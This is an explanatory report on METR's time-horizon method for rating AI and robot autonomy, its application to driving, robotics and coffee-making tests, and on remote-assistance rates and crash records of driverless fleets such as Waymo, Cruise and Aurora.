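The time-horizon method rates a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to complete it, whereas intervention counts use minutes of running time or of human help. METR developed the method for software. Researchers and hobbyists have since applied it to cars, robot arms and coffee-making robots, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

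### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour one involves making a financial program run 30 times faster.
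2. Professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the task's human time. Where too few people succeed, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
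5. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% horizon.

The curve is a logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β is typically about 0.6, so doubling t multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

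The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest software figures

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By the following spring, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The suite had few tasks that long, and most of their lengths were estimates. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only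 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured human times.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November, after METR had added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

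Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explained for METR that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour a system can replace with a 50% success rate. Even a week-long horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for a week. Software agents usually need less time than a person, but robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower, according to Rivière and Denain. A robot with a one-hour horizon might spend 3 to 10 hours on a task that takes a person one hour, so its running time would make it seem far more independent than a software agent with the same horizon.

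### A 60-minute horizon at 99% reliability

Few people would want a robot that fails half the time, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more. For a system with a 60-minute horizon at 50% success and a slope of 0.6, an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Since ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3, the task length must be halved 2.3 times, to about 12 minutes. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the 60 minutes must be halved 7.7 times, to about 18 seconds.

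Assuming a constant failure rate, as the MTBI formulas do, gives longer times. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers this model as an explanation of METR's results. Under this model, the same system would have a 0.5^(t / 60) chance of succeeding on a task of t minutes.

| Success rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
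| 80% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.2 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as 80% horizons. This fits the logistic column's ratio of about 5 better than the constant rate's ratio of about 3. But it is weak evidence for the logistic curve, because METR reads both horizons off that curve.

The two models also treat long tasks differently. With a constant failure rate, a 60-minute task is equivalent to 69 consecutive 52-second tasks, and the chance of completing all 69 is 50%. Under the logistic curve, the chance of completing an hour of 18-second tasks, about 200 of them, is 13%, so the system would be more likely to finish one hour-long task than an hour of short ones. This may be realistic for software, where an agent can find and fix its own mistakes before handing in the work, but a robot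 can't undo dropping a glass on someone's foot.

The 99% row matters most for machines that can injure people, but it is also the least certain. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The 18- and 52-second figures are therefore extrapolations.

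Even 99% reliability is a low standard for driving. At the human crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a person who drives for an hour at 30 miles per hour avoids a crash about 99.994% of the time. A suite of a few hundred tasks is too small to measure reliability that high.

### Tesla's driver assistance

In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for several other kinds of work, including driving with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. For the driving estimate, METR used Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and weighted the two types of road equally.

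Suppose a version averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the highway. METR assumed speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway, so the city half takes 100 minutes and the highway half takes 50. The mean time between disengagements is then 150 minutes. Multiplying that by ln 2, as in the formula for a 50% chance of an uninterrupted run, gives a horizon of 104 minutes.

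METR found that Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software and reasoning tasks doubled every 2 to 6 months. Converting Tesla's driving time to human time is reasonable because the car and a human driver take about as long to cover the same road. The same conversion would not work for the hospital robot's 83 minutes unless the robot moved as fast as a nurse.

But the result is MTBI multiplied by 0.69, so it has all the weaknesses of MTBI. METR acknowledges that owners may use the system only in conditions they know it can handle. Owners also decide when to take over, so the horizon could lengthen because they trust the system more, even if the system hasn't improved.

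METR considered the lack of Waymo data a bigger problem, since Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. But Waymo's published figures would have been difficult to use because the horizon varies widely with what counts as an interruption. At 30 miles per hour, its rate of one reported disengagement every 12,000 miles in California gives a horizon of about 277 hours. Counting every routine switch out of automated mode near Phoenix gives about 5 hours at most.

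### Making coffee with a borrowed pair of hands

In a 2025 test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person took the place of a robot, sending the model photographs of a flat and following its typed instructions for making coffee. The model made three mistakes that it couldn't recover from without help. By one estimate, an experienced person would need about 7 minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, which works out to one failure per 2.3 minutes of human time. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a horizon of 1.6 minutes, which METR rounds to about 2. The 95% interval is 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

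This horizon measures seeing and planning, because a person did all the gripping and pouring. The count also gives all mistakes equal weight. The model mistook cocoa for instant coffee and got the saucepan's position wrong. The second mistake would have led a robot following its instructions to light a gas burner with nothing on it, which is much worse than fetching the wrong jar.

Other people informally repeated the test with newer models, with mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a smaller and tidier home. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one arguable error, although the kitchen was next to the entrance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly for another tester. One of them repeatedly told the tester to press something that wasn't the power button, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken.

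Even a perfect run would be weak evidence of progress. By the rule of three, no failures in 7 human minutes shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time between failures is at least 2.3 minutes, which gives a horizon of at least 1.6 minutes. Sonnet, which failed three times, also had a horizon of 1.6 minutes.

### Simulated arms and the missing study of real ones

METR also estimated horizons for RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. It assumed that each of the 18 tasks would take a person as long as the demonstration supplied with it, rather than timing people. It had no success rates for individual tasks, so it couldn't check whether longer ones were harder. It used the slope of 0.6 from its software tasks to calculate the horizon that would produce each system's overall score.

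The estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose every task takes 10 seconds and an arm succeeds 80% of the time. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 50 seconds, a slope of 1.2 gives 22 seconds, and a slope of 0.3 gives about 4 minutes. All three horizons are longer than any task the arm attempted. METR warns that this method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

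No published study appears to have timed people and real robots on the same tasks, across a wide range of lengths, and fitted a horizon to the results. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian still described robotics as an opportunity for such work. The time and labor required may be one reason. Making six attempts at each of the 228 tasks in METR's suite takes 1,368 attempts, which software agents can make in parallel in about a day. If each attempt took an hour, a single robot arm would need 57 days of continuous work, and somebody would have to tidy up after every attempt.

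### Whether human time predicts difficulty for robots

A horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if most systems have a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. A benchmark of questions about videos failed this check. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under 2 minutes and 67% for clips of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) likewise found that success did not fall steeply as tasks got longer across a broad set of text-based job tasks.

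The link between human time and difficulty is stronger for METR's software tasks but still uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They suggest that human time may not be the best way to rate tasks for robots.

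Current robot performance supports that doubt. Lifting a box onto a conveyor and turning a key in a lock both take a person a few seconds. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots handle boxes and other items with over 99% reliability, while Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of challenges that included using a key. If human time explained that gap, a slope of 0.6 would imply that the harder task takes a person about 180 times as long. The comparison is rough because the robots differ, and a proper test would give one robot the whole range of tasks. Still, precision and touch seem to explain the gap far better than time does.

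### One long drive or many short ones

METR counts a set of a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, a rule that is hard to apply to driving. A ten-hour drive looks like many short tasks, because what a car does at a junction in the ninth hour rarely depends on what it did in the second. Ten people could each drive an hour of it. Under METR's rule, the drive might count as a task only as long as its hardest manoeuvre, perhaps a minute. Yet METR's Tesla estimate treats an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

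A driver on a long trip has to make some long-range decisions, such as how to plan fuel or charging stops and recover from wrong turns, but most disengagements probably have little to do with them. If all disengagements happen at junctions and engineers halve the rate of mistakes there, the horizon doubles even though the car can't do anything new. In software, by contrast, a longer horizon usually means that the agent can solve harder problems.

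By the same reasoning, some of the endurance runs in robotics count as short tasks. Figure's 200 hours of package sorting was a three-second task repeated about 250,000 times. Furniture assembly is a better example of a long physical task, because a panel installed backwards at the start may not cause trouble until the end. Rivière and Denain found demonstrations of only parts of it. In the one closest to full assembly, a robot positioned planks and a person drove all the screws.

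Tests of long physical tasks are still short by human standards. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, describes a set of robot challenges with two tasks labelled "long horizon": taking out the rubbish and frying an egg. Neither took longer than five minutes.

### Retries and response delay

METR's horizon depends on whether the system succeeds within the limit for each run, not on how long it takes or what mistakes it corrects along the way. Both omissions matter more when the system controls something physical.

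*RoboTeam* (2026) tested AI agents that move cubes using several robot arms. In the median relay task, which had seven steps, every handover failed at least once, but the agents completed eight of the nine relay tasks by retrying. A time horizon would count those eight as successes. *RoboTeam* points out that a simulated arm can simply pick up a dropped cube, while a failed step on a real robot can break a part or stop a production line. It considers the failure rate per step a better guide to practical use than the number of tasks completed.

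The agents were also slow. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 3.5 hours per benchmark task, although each step was as simple as moving one cube. Its agents spent 58% of their time thinking.

Such delays often don't affect the score, because most simulated benchmarks pause the world while the model thinks. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboClock*, tested what happens when the world keeps moving. Their benchmark has 60 simulated tasks with time limits, such as pressing an emergency stop within 3 seconds of a fault warning. They ran each system with the world paused during its thinking, and again with the delay counted. These are the success rates at the easiest level:

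| System | World paused | Delay counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 10.3% | 8.3% |

People who controlled the simulated robot remotely succeeded 96% of the time. Counting the delay moves π0.5 from last place to first among the systems in the table, because it reacts much faster than the general-purpose models, which have to reason in text. When the team reran GPT-6 Astra at different assumed writing speeds, its success rate rose from 5.7% at the slowest to 18.0% at the fastest, so most of its loss came from delay.

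Deadlines are also a problem for any scale based on human time. In one *RoboClock* task, the robot has to freeze when a light turns red, with a limit of 8 seconds at the easy level and 2 at the hard level. A person needs the same fraction of a second to react in both versions, so they would be equally difficult on such a scale.

*RoboClock* uses simplified physics, and a faster server or connection would improve its results. But a robot near people can't choose how long it has to respond. A model that takes ten seconds to recognise a child on the stairs may identify the child correctly but too late to act.

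### Small samples and public task lists

Critics of METR's software horizons raise problems that would also affect a physical version. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, points out that the best models' horizons that year lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, and its horizon was only 59 minutes.

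The essay also explains how a company could game the measure. The topics of METR's tasks are public, and many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could train its model on similar problems and lengthen the horizon without making the model much better at anything else. It might do this unintentionally, because it wants its models to have those skills anyway.

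A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, since other curves produce it too. An author of METR's paper agreed that the number and range of tasks were among the method's main weaknesses. METR (2026) then expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

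Testing on more tasks makes results harder to game, but a developer that chooses its own tasks can still get a flattering result. In *RoboClock*, the version of π0.5 trained on 45 tasks succeeded on 13.8% of attempts at those tasks with the world paused, and failed every attempt at the 15 tasks it hadn't trained on. A company that tested only the 45 training tasks could truthfully report a 13.8% success rate.

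The horizon also depends on which people are timed. If they work half as fast, every task becomes twice as long and the horizon doubles, although the machine is the same. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as its maintainers did. A robot company could lengthen its robot's horizon by timing people in a kitchen they had never used and testing the robot in one where it had trained for months.

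The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are therefore good enough for forecasting how fast AI is improving, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular robot is ready to work in a hospital, since that depends on the length of the horizon.

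*The "Length" of "Horizons"* raises the more basic objection that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. The essay also argues that benchmarks favour tasks with precise, checkable answers, which are the easiest to train on. One of the METR paper's authors replied by citing the paper's checks on more realistic work. In one of them, models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.

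Longer tasks may not solve these problems. A reply to another essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, says that METR's incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect, and that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. Most long physical jobs aren't fully self-contained either. Renovating a bathroom, for example, can involve late deliveries, other tradespeople and a customer who changes their mind. A test that left these out would probably overstate how well a robot would do in a real house.

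## How often driverless fleets need remote help

Driverless cars already meet the kind of disruption that most benchmarks leave out, and companies handle it partly by keeping people on call. Removing the safety driver ends nearly all disengagements, because nobody in the car can take over. But a remote assistant can still advise the car without causing a disengagement, because the automated system stays on. Measuring that help requires counting requests, staff or stranded cars, and companies publish little about any of them.

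### From request to answer

Waymo set out the process in its February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey:

1. The driving software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on alone.
2. The request goes to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The software keeps control of the car and keeps working on the problem. In the "vast majority" of cases it finds a solution before the agent answers.
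4. Otherwise the agent answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The software follows the advice or rejects it, and the agent returns to the pool.

Motional's cars typically stop, then send a proposed plan to a remote agent, who can approve or replace it. If that doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request for help, its software should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

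Tesla's staff can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can also drive it remotely, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool close to it, which lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour and fixed steering angles. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

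### Seven companies and one unanswered question

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Waymo, complaining that companies had told the public little about their remote staff (Markey, 2026), and he sent similar letters to six other companies. His 14 questions included how many remote sessions took place per mile or per trip, and what share of them changed the car's driving plan. All seven companies refused to say how often remote sessions took place, but most answered questions about where their staff work and how long signals take to travel. His office got some of the delay figures in follow-up correspondence.

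| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way network delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 miles per hour |
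| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the unused 2-mile-per-hour tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

Markey's office is concerned about these delays because research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though the office acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Network delay is probably the smaller part of the wait, since Waymo says a full exchange takes "a matter of seconds". At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds but 67 metres in 5 seconds, so it has to be able to stop or drive safely without an answer.

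The companies gave several reasons for withholding the frequency of remote help. Waymo called it a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the raw number is a poor measure of performance, because the software resolves most requests by itself. May Mobility said that its rate was always changing and that, without a standard definition, companies' figures weren't comparable and could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla left the question out of its numbered replies.

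May Mobility's objection is reasonable, but a regulator could meet it by setting a definition. The trade-secret argument is harder to judge from outside, though Motional disclosed how its mix of requests had changed. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, and by early 2026 only about 6% did. These percentages don't show how much the total number of requests changed. Suppose there were 1,000 requests in 2022, 900 of them about obstacles. If the other 100 stayed constant, the total has dropped to about 106. But the total could also still be 1,000, with 940 requests about other things.

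### The wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software followed it in the school bus case. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for the bus on 12 January. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings, which don't explain the agent's mistake.

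The software's check on advice presumably works best when a suggestion conflicts with what the sensors detect. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The check is much less useful when the software requests help because it can't interpret the scene. In Austin, the software may have had no confident answer of its own to compare with the agent's.

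The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain this error. Network delay is also an unlikely cause, because the car was standing still. The help made things worse, since the car might have stayed where it was if it had received no answer.

Mistakes like this are a good reason to know the request rate. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets an answer every 10 miles, and one in every 10,000 answers is dangerously wrong. The fleet would get 40 dangerous answers a week. If it got an answer only every 1,000 miles, with the same error rate, it would get about two dangerous answers every five weeks.

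### Cruise's figures from 2023

The fullest public figures for a robotaxi fleet are three years old and come from Cruise. The New York Times reported that remote workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to The Robot Report. Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that they assisted the cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023) reports that, according to the company, a remote session typically occurred every four to five miles. The car often started the session before it was certain to need help. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

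These numbers are consistent with each other. At an average of 12 miles per hour, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2–4% of that time is 24 seconds to a minute per session. An assistant covering 15 cars that each needed help 2% of the time would have been busy for 30% of a shift, rising to 80% with 20 cars that each needed help 4% of the time.

In the year to November 2022, Cruise reported one disengagement every 96,000 miles for its cars with safety drivers. Its remote sessions in 2023 were about 20,000 times as frequent. The two figures cover different operations, and most of the sessions were probably very different from emergency takeovers. Still, the 96,000-mile figure greatly overstates how far a Cruise car could drive without human help.

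### What a staffing ratio limits

Waymo hasn't published a request rate, but its letter contains enough to calculate an upper limit on the time its agents spend helping. About 70 agents are on duty at any moment, which is 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars drive more than 4 million miles in that time, so the agents have at most 10.6 seconds per mile. If each agent handles one request at a time:

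requests per mile × average seconds per request ≤ 10.6

| Average time per request | Most requests the agents could handle |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 per mile |
| 30 seconds | 1 every 3 miles |
| 2 minutes | 1 every 11 miles |
| 10 minutes | 1 every 57 miles |

Every row would keep the agents equally busy, so the staffing figure can't show which row is closest to the real request rate. That rate could be far lower than any in the table, because companies need spare staff for busy periods. It could also be higher than all of them if the software withdraws many requests before an agent spends any time on them. The calculation also doesn't account for how serious the requests are, so ten seconds spent confirming that a cabin is clean counts the same as ten seconds spent deciding whether a school bus is loading children.

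Comparing ratios between companies is also difficult. Waymo had over 3,000 cars in February, or about 43 per agent, compared with Cruise's 15 to 20. But many of Waymo's cars are parked or charging at any moment. At an average speed of 15 miles per hour, driving 4 million miles a week takes about 1,600 cars on the road at once, or 23 per agent. At 20 miles per hour, it takes about 1,200, or 17 per agent. If Cruise counted only cars in service, the two companies' ratios may have been similar. Waymo's ratio may have changed since, because it grew from six cities in February to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

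This ratio is a fan-out in commercial service, and a company could improve it by letting its cars wait longer for answers, but that would delay the drivers stuck behind them. An average ratio also doesn't show how long cars wait when many need help at once. If each request took two minutes, 70 agents could answer 35 a minute, so if 1,000 cars requested help at the same time, the last would wait nearly half an hour. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, which should prevent some of these queues.

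### Loads without on-site support

Aurora publishes a measure of how much help its trucks get, but it leaves out remote assistance. Its Autonomy Performance Indicator is the percentage of miles that a truck drives without support from a person on board or at the roadside. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) explains that miles with remote input count as miles without support. So do miles where a person helped but Aurora later decided, partly by simulation, that the truck hadn't needed the help.

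Aurora also reports the share of loads that score 100% and considers this a strong indicator of progress. The later figures below come from Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), published just after driverless service began on 27 April 2025.

| Period | Loads with no on-site support |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 79% |
| The same quarter without its first two weeks | 88% |
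| January to March 2025 | 88% |
| The same quarter, launch software only | 95% |

A software fault affected the first two weeks of the 2024 quarter. If Aurora hauled the same number of loads each week, only about 30% of the loads in those two weeks were hauled without support. One bad release can matter more than months of gradual improvement, and a quarterly average partly hides its effect.

On-site support lowers the indicator's score because, Aurora says, it will be the most expensive kind of support. That makes the indicator a sensible measure of cost. Aurora says the share of loads that need no on-site support will never reach 100%, because trucks will still get blown tyres. The indicator is less useful as a measure of independence, because a truck that needed remote advice every mile could still score 100%, and Aurora could raise the score by moving work from roadside technicians to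 remote staff.

PlusAI, another company developing self-driving trucks, publishes the share of trips its trucks complete without remote assistance. That share was 85.2% in the first half of 2026, up from 79% in the previous six months, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The share of trips that needed assistance therefore fell by about 30%, from 21% to 14.8%. The 85.2% figure depends on trip length. If requests for assistance arrive at a constant rate, splitting every trip in half would raise it to about 92%. Still, PlusAI's decision to publish the figure weakens the claim that companies have to keep such numbers secret.

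### Stranded cars

People outside the company notice when remote help fails or comes too late. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco after fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some lost power and needed towing. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. No exact count seems to be public, and "dozens" is too vague to calculate a rate. California's immobilization reports should eventually provide better figures, though not for cars that need only advice to get moving.

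Waiting for help isn't always safe. In November 2026 a Waymo car got stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego and reversed through a lowered barrier to get off them, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. It isn't clear whether a remote assistant was involved.

Emergency workers also provide help that could easily go unrecorded in a company's remote-assistance log. In The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026), a passenger recalls Los Angeles firefighters opening the car door to ask if he was OK. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses. A fleet could therefore take up more of firefighters' time even as it needs less help from its own staff.

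### What a useful report would contain

Markey's office treats the frequency of remote help as evidence of the cars' "true level of autonomy". That frequency would be evidence of how long the cars can go without people, but it would probably be a poor guide to crashes. A safety driver can brake instantly, whereas Waymo says its remote requests aren't designed for avoiding collisions in real time. Remote assistants are more likely to prevent slower kinds of harm, such as by moving a car out of an ambulance's way. Until the companies publish their request rates, outsiders can't test whether the rates predict either kind of harm.

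A single total of remote sessions would also mix very different events. Some of Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or clean, and each check could count as one session. The NTSB says that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. That response could also count as one session.

Ranking companies by that total could even make the cars more dangerous, because the easiest way to reduce requests is to let the software guess more often when it is uncertain. In Austin, the car was right to stop and its question about the bus was reasonable, but the answer it received was wrong.

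A report that allowed fair comparisons would need at least:

- driverless miles, hours and trips, divided by city and type of road
- the number of requests, with those that the software resolved alone listed separately
- the kind of help: a routine confirmation, a suggested path, remote driving or a visit to the car
- how often the answer changed what the car did, how often the software rejected it, and how often an audit found it wrong
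- how long cars waited, including the slowest 1% of cases, and how long they blocked traffic
- the number of cases in which an independent reviewer judged that the car would probably have caused harm without help
- the hours worked by remote staff, contractors and roadside crews

The companies already collect much of this information. Waymo logs every interaction and measures whether its agents answer correctly and how long they take. May Mobility reviews its database for sessions that staff could have handled better. Judging probable harm would be the hardest part, and outsiders would need to check a sample of cases the companies classed as routine.

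### Proposals since the investigation

In March 2026 Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, though he accepted that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. He also promised a bill covering the assistants' location, delays and qualifications, with "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill could require companies to publish their request rates. None of the seven companies appears to have published these rates voluntarily since.

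Other proposals address what happens when cars get stuck, or who helps them. A federal bill introduced in July would set national standards to keep robotaxis from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas has adopted rules requiring licences and emergency response plans. Rogelberg's *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026) reports that in September the city was considering whether to require paid safety monitors inside the cars. If those monitors could take over the driving, the cars would again have disengagements.

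A revised bill in Washington, DC, dated 9 November, comes closest to regulating remote help itself. It would let the city's regulator limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold driving licences, and set ratios of operators to vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A minimum ratio should shorten waits for help, but the city would still need separate reports to learn how often the cars request it.

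## Crash records of vehicles with no driver

Crashes per driverless mile measure harm directly. Analysts don't have to judge what the car would have done without a takeover, because no driver was there to take over. The crash rate is therefore the standard for judging disengagements, hard braking and other measures meant to forecast harm. But the rate doesn't reflect how much remote help the cars got.

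### The federal crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, explains that the order covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which a person has to supervise. Companies must report qualifying crashes if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact.

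Companies report crashes involving driver assistance only if there is an airbag deployment, a tow-away, an injury, a death, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist, according to Electrek. For automated driving systems, they also report many minor collisions. A bump that damages another car's door could therefore enter the record if a Tesla robotaxi caused it, but not if a customer's supervised Tesla did.

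The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other companies' crash rates can't be calculated because such data isn't available for them.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

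| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 the benchmark predicts, and 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58. Waymo uses the Poisson distribution for its confidence intervals, which gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of 3. Even 8.8 would be 85% below 58, so three crashes are enough to show a large reduction.

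Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and traffic volumes for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and Waymo's own record counts each of its vehicles.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most.
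4. For injury crashes only, they add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA puts the missing share at 32%, so the police count has to be divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

Without the last step, the injury benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two of them. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The overall injury estimate has changed little while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

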